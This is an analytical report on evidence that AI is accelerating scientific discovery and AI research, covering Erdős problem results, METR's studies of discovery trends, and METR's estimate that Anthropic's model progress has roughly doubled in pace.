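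With only two successes, Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10% (95% confidence interval). Two successes against none would also be weak evidence on its own that Astra is better than the other models, but Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved its original two problems every time and three others at least once.

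| Problem | What Erdős wanted to know | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small the largest number can be in a set whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether a network can be very close to two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
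| 548 | Whether a network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible for networks that avoid a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A company could truthfully have announced that Astra solved Problem 74 for $47 without mentioning that the attempts together cost more than $220,000 (about $44,000 for each problem solved) or that all 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed.

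Problem 1, probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The first four powers of two, 1, 2, 4 and 8, form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction had brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2^n. Astra refuted the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

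The test may underestimate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while turning it into code. That extra task can be large, as with the 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another test, which needed no code because people graded it. Four AI systems attempted ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten. The researchers note that those problems may have been too easy for current systems, whereas Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty.

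Within two months of the test's release on 1 September, the total had risen. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them with the model behind OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Solving a quarter of the problems in about two months is remarkable, but it isn't comparable to Astra's 3%, because the 17 solutions come from different people and systems, with no common budget or limit on attempts.

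The score could also jump without progress having accelerated. If many problems are about equally difficult for AI, a steadily improving model will solve hardly any of them for a while and then solve many in quick succession. A fair comparison would give OpenAI's newer model the same test and budget, using only problems whose solutions it could not have seen in training.

### What a discovery implies about an intelligence explosion

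A single verified discovery shows that an AI system, with whatever human help it had, can solve at least one problem of that difficulty. It does not show how fast AI's abilities are improving or why.

A mathematical discovery can raise the probability of an intelligence explosion, because an explosion would bring such results sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone had put the chance of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 at 45% if an explosion had started and 30% if progress was fast but steady. By the likelihood-ratio test, the proof would raise that person's estimate of the probability that an explosion had started from 20% to 27%. In reality, nobody had a reliable forecast of when steady progress would lead to such a proof. The proof would be strong evidence only for someone who had good reason to think that steady progress could not have produced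 it so soon.

Solving a famous problem is weaker evidence of an AI system's ability than it seems. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that a person who had produced one of OpenAI's October results on the Riemann hypothesis would instantly receive a Fields Medal. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem can require only a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

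It matters more that general models made these discoveries, since a system limited to writing proofs could not take over AI research. But companies had been building more general models for years, so people would also expect this success in mathematics from steady progress. The evidence would be stronger if the same model, with no further training, made advances in machine learning that experts considered equally difficult.

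People also chose the problems. Erdős and Green wrote the lists, Mathew prompted the question about the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI turned to Navier–Stokes because of rumours. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance result, has written that finding the right intermediate statements is often much harder for him than proving them. Claude must have found many such statements for the Riemann proof, so choosing questions is no longer a purely human skill, but Claude had a precise final goal. Full automation of AI research also requires the ability to repeatedly choose research questions whose answers experts find valuable. An AI that showed this ability would be stronger evidence for an intelligence explosion than another solved problem would.

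New concepts would be similarly informative, but they take time to recognise. The unit distance disproof mostly recombined existing ideas. Bloom expected solutions to his 68 problems to contain important new ideas, though he and Adamczewski caution that mathematicians have only begun to study Astra's solutions. It would be a good sign if other researchers used an AI's idea to solve problems it was not designed for, but that could take years to become clear. By then, researchers would probably know from other measurements whether an explosion was under way in 2026.

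Discoveries that help to build better AI would make the clearest difference, because an intelligence explosion depends on them, but almost none of these results help. International Business Times notes that the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may not help AI development much either, even though the hypothesis concerns the speed of algorithms. An algorithm that is faster in theory can be slower on every problem small enough for a real computer, and most of the work of training a model is multiplying matrices, which the hypothesis does not cover. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is far less impressive than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it has directly helped AI development more.

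## Whether discovery as a whole has sped up

A long list of AI discoveries doesn't show how many discoveries there would have been without AI. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR tried to get round this problem in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published on 14 August 2026, by ignoring who or what made each discovery. They collected public records that go back years, such as counts of software flaws, solutions to listed problems and the speed of well-known algorithms. They looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible.

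This method captures undisclosed AI use, and it doesn't credit AI with results that people would have produced just as soon without it. But it can't show what caused a change in slope, and seven months is a short time in which to detect one. Most of the data also come from before the summer, which is roughly when Amodei says AI began to advance drastically faster.

Cunningham and Rush found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a probable one in mathematics, and no clear one in the efficiency of algorithms.

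### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. The table shows how many vulnerabilities developers disclosed in cURL, which transfers data over the internet; OpenSSL, which encrypts connections; the Firefox browser; and Microsoft's products. The fourth column is based on disclosures continuing at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
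|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, plus 9 unconfirmed |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Flaws credited to AI account for much of the rise at cURL and OpenSSL but very little at Firefox and Microsoft. Without its 37 AI-credited flaws, Firefox would still be on course for about 2.5 times its 2025 total. AI tools probably found some of the remaining flaws without being credited. People may have found others by searching harder with traditional methods because they feared what attackers with AI would find.

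Many of the new flaws are minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws that AI is credited with finding have the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the databases that record severity, the more serious categories also grew, but generally more slowly.

The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more published vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so exploitation could still rise to match. It could also stay low because developers fixed the flaws first, in which case the extra discoveries were very useful.

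### Mathematics and the number of papers

Papers are the easiest thing to count in mathematics. Researchers posted 377 combinatorics papers to the online archive arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. Cunningham and Rush don't treat these counts as a measure of discovery, since AI also makes it easier to write papers with little substance.

Fixed lists of open problems are a better measure of whether discovery has sped up, because nobody can add easy problems to raise the score. Mathematicians solved 13 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the seven and a half months before METR's note, mathematicians and AI systems solved three more, counting the half-solved Problem 100 as one. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, a period that long would have three or more about 11% of the time, so this is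 only weak evidence that the rate has risen. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry shows no acceleration. People have solved 17 of them, 13 by 2010, and AI is not credited in any of the solutions.

The case for an acceleration in mathematics is stronger now than it was in August, because the Riemann hypothesis was proved in the autumn and a Navier–Stokes proof is under examination. Before then, Cunningham and Rush had considered the Millennium Prize Problems too few to show a trend, since mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years.

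There are enough Erdős problems to show a trend, but the dates of their solutions are unreliable. METR gave each solution the year of the paper that Bloom's website cites for it. Bloom warns against using his site to judge how quickly people are solving problems, because a solution can be decades old when he hears of it. In METR's reconstructed series, the pace of solutions rises in 2024 and again in 2026. Cunningham and Rush cannot explain the first rise, which came before the wave of AI solutions, and whatever caused it may also have contributed to the second.

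*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) covers research more broadly and finds much less change. Brand downloaded arXiv's catalogue for the past twenty years and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers in the artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had sped up only slightly, if at all. Papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Established researchers were named on more papers, mostly because they were working in larger teams, and their output was roughly flat once Brand divided the credit among co-authors.

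Brand also tested whether mathematicians were using AI to check their work. If they were, the errors that AI can catch should have become rarer. He had AI agents review 4,800 proofs and found that, if anything, the error rate rose in 2025, partly because of slips in algebra that a language model could easily have corrected. The agents' own mistakes matter little for this test as long as they are equally common for every year's papers.

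Brand's results are consistent with METR's. He published in June, and the number of combinatorics papers had only begun to rise after January. His explanation is that many scientists have not yet worked AI into their research, which would also account for the uncorrected algebra. But AI companies adopt their own tools far faster than the average university department does, so AI research could speed up while science as a whole stayed slow for years. That limits what his study implies about an intelligence explosion.

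The two studies share some weaknesses. AI agents gathered and analysed METR's data, and Cunningham and Rush expect that mistakes remain despite their checks. Brand also relied heavily on an AI coding agent. Both studies mostly count things without weighing their importance, so a paper proving the Riemann hypothesis would count as much as one proving a minor lemma. Brand used a language model to assess whether theorems had become more novel or important. The assessment showed no change, but he doesn't trust the model's judgement on this.

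### The efficiency of algorithms

METR's finding about algorithms is the most important of its three for an intelligence explosion. More efficient training lets a company do more research on the same chips, so algorithmic discovery would have to speed up in a software-driven explosion.

METR found seven public series with enough history to show a trend.

| Series | What it measures | Record up to August 2026 |
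|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | Regular improvements since September 2025; five credit AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the record by about 23% |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
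| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of optimisation problems | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed portion of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | How fast the work grows with the size of the matrices | Fell by only 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024 |

None of the seven series had clearly sped up. This surprised Cunningham and Rush, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. As of 22 November, METR's *Notes* page listed no follow-up, but later results are relevant to two of the series.

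The nanoGPT contest is the closest of the seven to real AI research. Anyone can submit a change that makes the same small model train faster on the same eight chips. At least one winning idea, the Muon optimiser (a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training), was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The contest has had fast and slow periods. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 3 between May 2024 and January 2025, mostly by adopting techniques that the rest of the field already used. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that the record then barely moved until July 2025, after which it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October. By March 2026 it was about 1 minute 26 seconds. The record fell by roughly 7% a month over the summer and early autumn of 2025 and 9% a month afterwards, so most of the acceleration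 came before METR's January breakpoint. Unacknowledged use of AI could explain the acceleration, as Cunningham and Rush suggest, but the record fell even faster in 2024.

In April, METR (2026) examined the first 77 records and rated the depth of the ideas behind them. Four records credited an AI system, and their ideas were all shallow or moderate, such as a better use of chip memory. But one system noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people, especially since most human records were not based on deep ideas either. Shallow and moderate ideas together accounted for a 21-fold speed-up out of a total of 31-fold.

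### The record for multiplying matrices

METR's verdict on the matrix-multiplication exponent went out of date within days. The exponent, written ω, describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices get larger:

operations ∝ n^ω, for two matrices with n rows and n columns

The method taught in school has an exponent of 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. With an exponent of 2.371, the record when METR wrote, doubling n multiplies it by 5.2.

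On 17 August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger et al., 2026) lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177 by finding better settings for a technique that mathematicians had used for decades. About 40% of the gain came from AlphaEvolve and the rest from methods the researchers designed themselves. The improvement was slightly smaller than the last one people had made without AI. In early October, Zadeh used generative AI to help him lower the record by about another 0.00002 in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026).

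Then OpenAI's unreleased model brought the exponent down to 2.25. Based on Zadeh's table of past records, that drop is 28 times as large as all earlier progress since 1990. Arnold Schönhage made a larger step in 1981, lowering the exponent by more than twice as much. But the OpenAI model's result came from a new approach, based on multiplying polynomials, and outsiders have confirmed the result. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, reworked the proof so that it holds for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

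One of METR's seven series has jumped, though one jump doesn't establish a new trend. That series also has the least effect on AI. Training a model is mostly matrix multiplication, but the exponent only describes what happens as matrices grow without limit. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turns OpenAI's argument into an explicit algorithm and calls it "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would be slower than ordinary methods on any matrix people actually use.

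The series may now be over. Amanov and his co-authors proved that the ingredients of OpenAI's proof cannot take the exponent below 2.25, and in November OpenAI claimed that no other method can either. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that this claim still needs independent review. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) adds that the Lean proof covers only calculations without division. If the claim is right, the exponent will not fall further, however good AI becomes.

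### Why some fields sped up and others did not

Cunningham and Rush offer four possible explanations for the uneven pattern: data quality, the difficulty of the work, spending on it, and secrecy.

Data quality explains little of why some series appear to speed up and others don't. If poor data were hiding an acceleration in algorithms, the best-kept series should show it most clearly, but they don't. Stockfish, for example, has improved steadily in tests where a third party plays every new version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. The Erdős series appears to speed up even though its dates are unreliable. What the series count may explain more of the difference.

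Every new vulnerability adds one to the total, while an algorithm enters the record only if it beats all earlier ones. Suppose people make independent attempts at a problem, each equally likely to be the best so far. The expected number of records after n attempts is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which comes to about 7.5 for 1,000 attempts and 8.2 for 2,000. Doubling the effort would double the number of vulnerabilities found but add less than one record. The nanoGPT contest is kinder than this, because contestants build on one another's ideas. Still, AI could speed up both kinds of search equally and produce a visible bend in only one of the graphs.

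Difficulty partly explains this pattern. A large program may contain hundreds of flaws that nobody has looked for, whereas hundreds of people have already worked on Stockfish. If difficulty is the main reason, extra money should achieve little until models match the best specialists, and then they should start to break records quickly. Progress on the matrix-multiplication exponent went this way. AlphaEvolve helped refine the old technique slightly, and two months later a stronger model found a new one.

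The spending explanation, by contrast, implies that the discovery of algorithms would speed up even with today's models if people paid for as much searching as they do in security. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. No public effort on algorithms comes close, but Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a sizeable one. In May, the company let two AI agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, the best agent had cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

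People may make such improvements more cheaply than the agents did. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each 1% improvement in the main nanoGPT contest takes 16 hours of skilled work, worth about $2,500. If an hour on a chip cost $2, the agents' 2% improvement would have cost $28,000 in chip time alone. The comparison is crude, since fewer steps don't always mean less time and METR's figure leaves out the chips that people used. But it doesn't suggest that moderately higher spending would have transformed the contest in May.

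The agents soon improved. In Prime Intellect's August results, Claude Fable 5 started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and got down to 2,726 in about nine days. The human record was by then 2,600, so the model had closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the record. Some of that progress may have been recall, because ideas from the contest are widespread online and could have been in its training data. The human record had also fallen by 13% since May, much more than the agents had lowered it, although the people involved may have had help from AI.

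Secrecy is the remaining explanation, and the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Developers have to publish vulnerabilities so that users will install the repairs, but an AI company that discovers a cheaper way to train its models has a strong incentive to keep it secret. The company loses nothing by publishing a theorem about enormous matrices, so the public record will tend to contain the algorithmic discoveries that help rivals least. Anthropic has also restricted how much its public Claude models help with building frontier language models, so contestants who use them may have weaker tools than Anthropic's own staff.

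Secrecy cannot explain the whole pattern, because Stockfish is an open project and its rate of progress hasn't changed. But if secrecy is why the public record of AI training methods is flat, the cost of companies' own training should be falling faster than the nanoGPT record. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is consistent with that. The flat public series are therefore only weak evidence against an explosion, since they would look much the same if the companies were making faster progress and not publishing it.

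## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The public record can't show how fast AI companies are improving their own models, so the best evidence comes from inside one of them, Anthropic. Using internal data that outsiders could not see, METR estimated in November that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Other figures for Anthropic range from 1.5 to 12 times, largely because they measure different things. An engineer can merge eight times as much code and feel twelve times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

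### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work with the company between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined records of training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

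The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares two rates of growth:

acceleration = AECI points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ AECI points gained per year before October 2025

The ratio came to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two. But the interval doesn't cover every choice the analysts made, and when METR varied those choices, it got ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9. METR's overall conclusion, a doubling that could be closer to 1.3 or 3, therefore depends partly on a judgement about which analysis to trust. The project's staff disagreed, although most came to accept the doubling.

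The ratio depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores understated how fast the company was improving. If the old pace was 36% faster than those scores showed, a true ratio of 1.4 would be measured as 1.9. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's trend would be the better guide to its progress.

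It is also possible that Anthropic really did improve unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. The acceleration would then be real, but partly a return to a normal pace.

Similar doubts had come up in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview scored unexpectedly well. Anthropic calculated that the model was 5.8 points above a trend rising by about 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the same trend, within the margin of error. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd listed three possible explanations besides help from AI. Mythos could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after a slow period, or Anthropic could have used an unusual amount of computing power to train this one model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it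 was about five times as large.

METR's data weaken two of these explanations. Anthropic finished training three more unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the estimate no longer depends on Mythos. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute has been growing for years, which helps explain AI's steady improvement, but it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. Catching up remains a serious possibility, especially since the ratio for all developers is only 1.4.

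The AECI also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define (Associated Press, via ETV Bharat). Anthropic's models also solve a growing share of its benchmark problems, which makes further progress harder to detect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure in public models too. The error could go in either direction, because METR has seen signs that AECI growth sometimes understates growth in AI's real-world effects.

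The finding carries more weight because METR did not expect it. Its staff thought that a clear acceleration would require remarkable growth in some other input, given diminishing returns and the industry's dependence on ever more computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The central estimate of 1.9 is well above that range. By the likelihood-ratio test, a result that was unlikely under steady progress is stronger evidence than another benchmark record, though how much stronger depends on whether the estimate is accurate.

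METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny describes two further weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests the estimate is wrong, but a second team with the same access could test how much it depends on a few people's judgement.

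### The pace without AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. This doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research, or that progress would fall by 80% without it. The share applies only to the increase over the old pace. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, the increase is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that:

pace without AI's extra help = 2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

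On this reading, Anthropic would be moving 20% faster than before even without AI, so AI makes the company about 1.67 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

The calculation adds the two contributions. They would multiply instead if better tools made every other improvement more productive. In that case, if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. Adding and multiplying give similar answers. METR's uncertainty about the pace and AI's share affects the result far more, as the table shows for the additive calculation.

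| Present pace (old pace = 1) | AI's share of the increase | Pace without AI's extra help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50% | 1.15 | 1.13 times |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.23 times |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.33 times |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.67 times |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.14 times |

So AI's contribution could range from a modest improvement to more than a doubling. These figures also leave out any help Anthropic's staff got from AI between March 2024 and October 2025, because that help is part of the old pace. If that help had made research 10% faster, the central estimate of AI's total effect would rise from 1.67 to 1.83.

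The 80% applies only to October 2026, not to the whole year that the 1.9 covers. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's part has grown since. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, and gives the gains from reinforcement learning as an example. Such gains may fade as researchers use up the method's easiest improvements, whereas help from AI should increase as the models get better.

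METR's attribution of the speedup to AI is more speculative than its measurement of the pace, because new staff, data and experiments could also have contributed. The interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though METR found them hard to interpret.

Anthropic could get a firmer answer by letting a random half of its research projects use the newest internal model and restricting the others to a model from a year earlier. If both groups made progress at nearly the same rate, METR's 80% figure would be far too high. But the company might not want to slow down half of its research, and ideas from one group would help the other.

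### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

In the months before METR's report, Anthropic published several more cautious statements about its speed. Two appeared in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

| When | Document | What Anthropic reported |
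|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "plausible" that the true figure is above 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times as fast, with no sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| Autumn | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times as fast |
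| Early November | Share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |

These statements and METR's estimate are more consistent than they first appear. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 arose because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The September statement is about the effect of AI alone. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's own effect is a factor of about 1.67, so overall progress can double without AI alone doubling it.

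The August statement is harder to defend. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is literally below 2, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. One would expect the opposite from a company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors.

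A twofold speedup matters because it is part of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of that research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

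Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Based on the public report and the policy, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion depends on what "attributable" means. METR's central estimates meet both conditions if AI only has to be the main reason for a doubling, but a factor of 1.67 is too low if AI has to double the pace by itself. The estimates are also uncertain enough that the pace may not have doubled.

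In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On the day METR published the review, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its policy. A useful analysis would give the overall pace and AI's contribution to it as separate numbers, since much of the disagreement comes from mixing the two.

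### Code is a poor measure of research

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared projects) in May 2026. That share alone doesn't show a speed-up. At an 80% share, the total amount of code would be five times as large if engineers wrote as much as before, but unchanged if they wrote only a fifth as much.

According to Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer at the company stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, as models became able to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. The company doesn't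 reward engineers for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad their totals, but Claude may still use more lines than a person would for the same job.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what eight times as much code implies about research output. He assumed each line is as good and concise as lines from before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output.

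A simple model with invented shares shows how such an inference works. Suppose that research combines code with other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results:

research output ∝ code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here s is the weight of coding in research. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s. This factor is 2.8 if s is 1/2, 2 if s is 1/3, and 1.7 if s is 1/4. If half of the code adds nothing, useful code rises only fourfold, and the three factors fall to 2, 1.6 and 1.4.

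The assumption about quality is therefore crucial, and Anthropic's own caveat about quantity casts doubt on it. Kwa presents his conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His estimate is compatible with METR's smaller one because he estimated the output of individual researchers, while METR measured the improvement of the company's models. Researchers who get twice as much done still have to wait for chips and training runs, so the models can improve more slowly than the researchers' output rises.

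### What employees report

The highest estimates come from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was about twice the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the company.

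Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company could be speeding up by much less. Suppose AI makes 44% of the work behind each new model 12 times as fast, while the rest, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes about 1.67 times as fast, which matches METR's central estimates. If AI made the same 44% only six times as fast, the whole process would still be 1.58 times as fast. Under these assumptions, doubling the speedup that employees report makes the company only about 6% faster.

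Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

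Some of this distrust goes back to an experiment that METR published in 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, gave them 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%.

Developers thought their tasks had taken 80% of the usual time when they had really taken 119%, so they underestimated the time by a factor of about 1.5. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, but people may still have trouble judging their own speed. If Anthropic's employees made an error of the same size, a reported factor of 12 would really be about 8, still far above METR's estimate for the company. Such an error could explain only part of the difference, and the work that AI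 doesn't speed up would have to explain the rest.

A broader survey gave lower figures. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of respondents' work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by a median of 3. Speed can rise more than value when people spend the time they save on less important tasks. For example, a researcher might make ten charts in the time two used to take, but learn nothing from the extra eight.

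METR also asked people to estimate the effect on value at three dates, using the same wording for each. They put it at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first estimate was recalled a year later and the last is a guess, so they aren't a measured trend. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported effects. The respondents expected the benefit to keep growing at a moderate pace, whereas the estimates in the Anthropic polls doubled within months.

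### How much work AI leads

Anthropic's automation index is meant to measure who is in charge of the company's AI research and development. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much research has sped up either. If Claude completed its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with most of the work it doesn't lead would raise that figure, while the time Claude takes and the supervision it needs would lower it. The index is better evidence of how quickly Anthropic is handing over responsibility to Claude. The share that Claude leads grew at least 26-fold in six months, while METR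 estimates that the pace of progress has only doubled compared with the period before October 2025.

The definitions make a large difference. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 study of 132 Anthropic engineers, who could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude. Yet by the index, Claude led less than 1% of research and development six months later. Both results can be right, because the engineers mainly delegated tedious tasks. Putting figures from different Anthropic studies on a single graph would therefore be misleading.

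On 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This helps explain how OpenAI could make the announcement even though, in Naam's analysis, its models could reliably finish only much shorter tasks without help. The announcement doesn't establish how much the system speeds up improvements to OpenAI's models.

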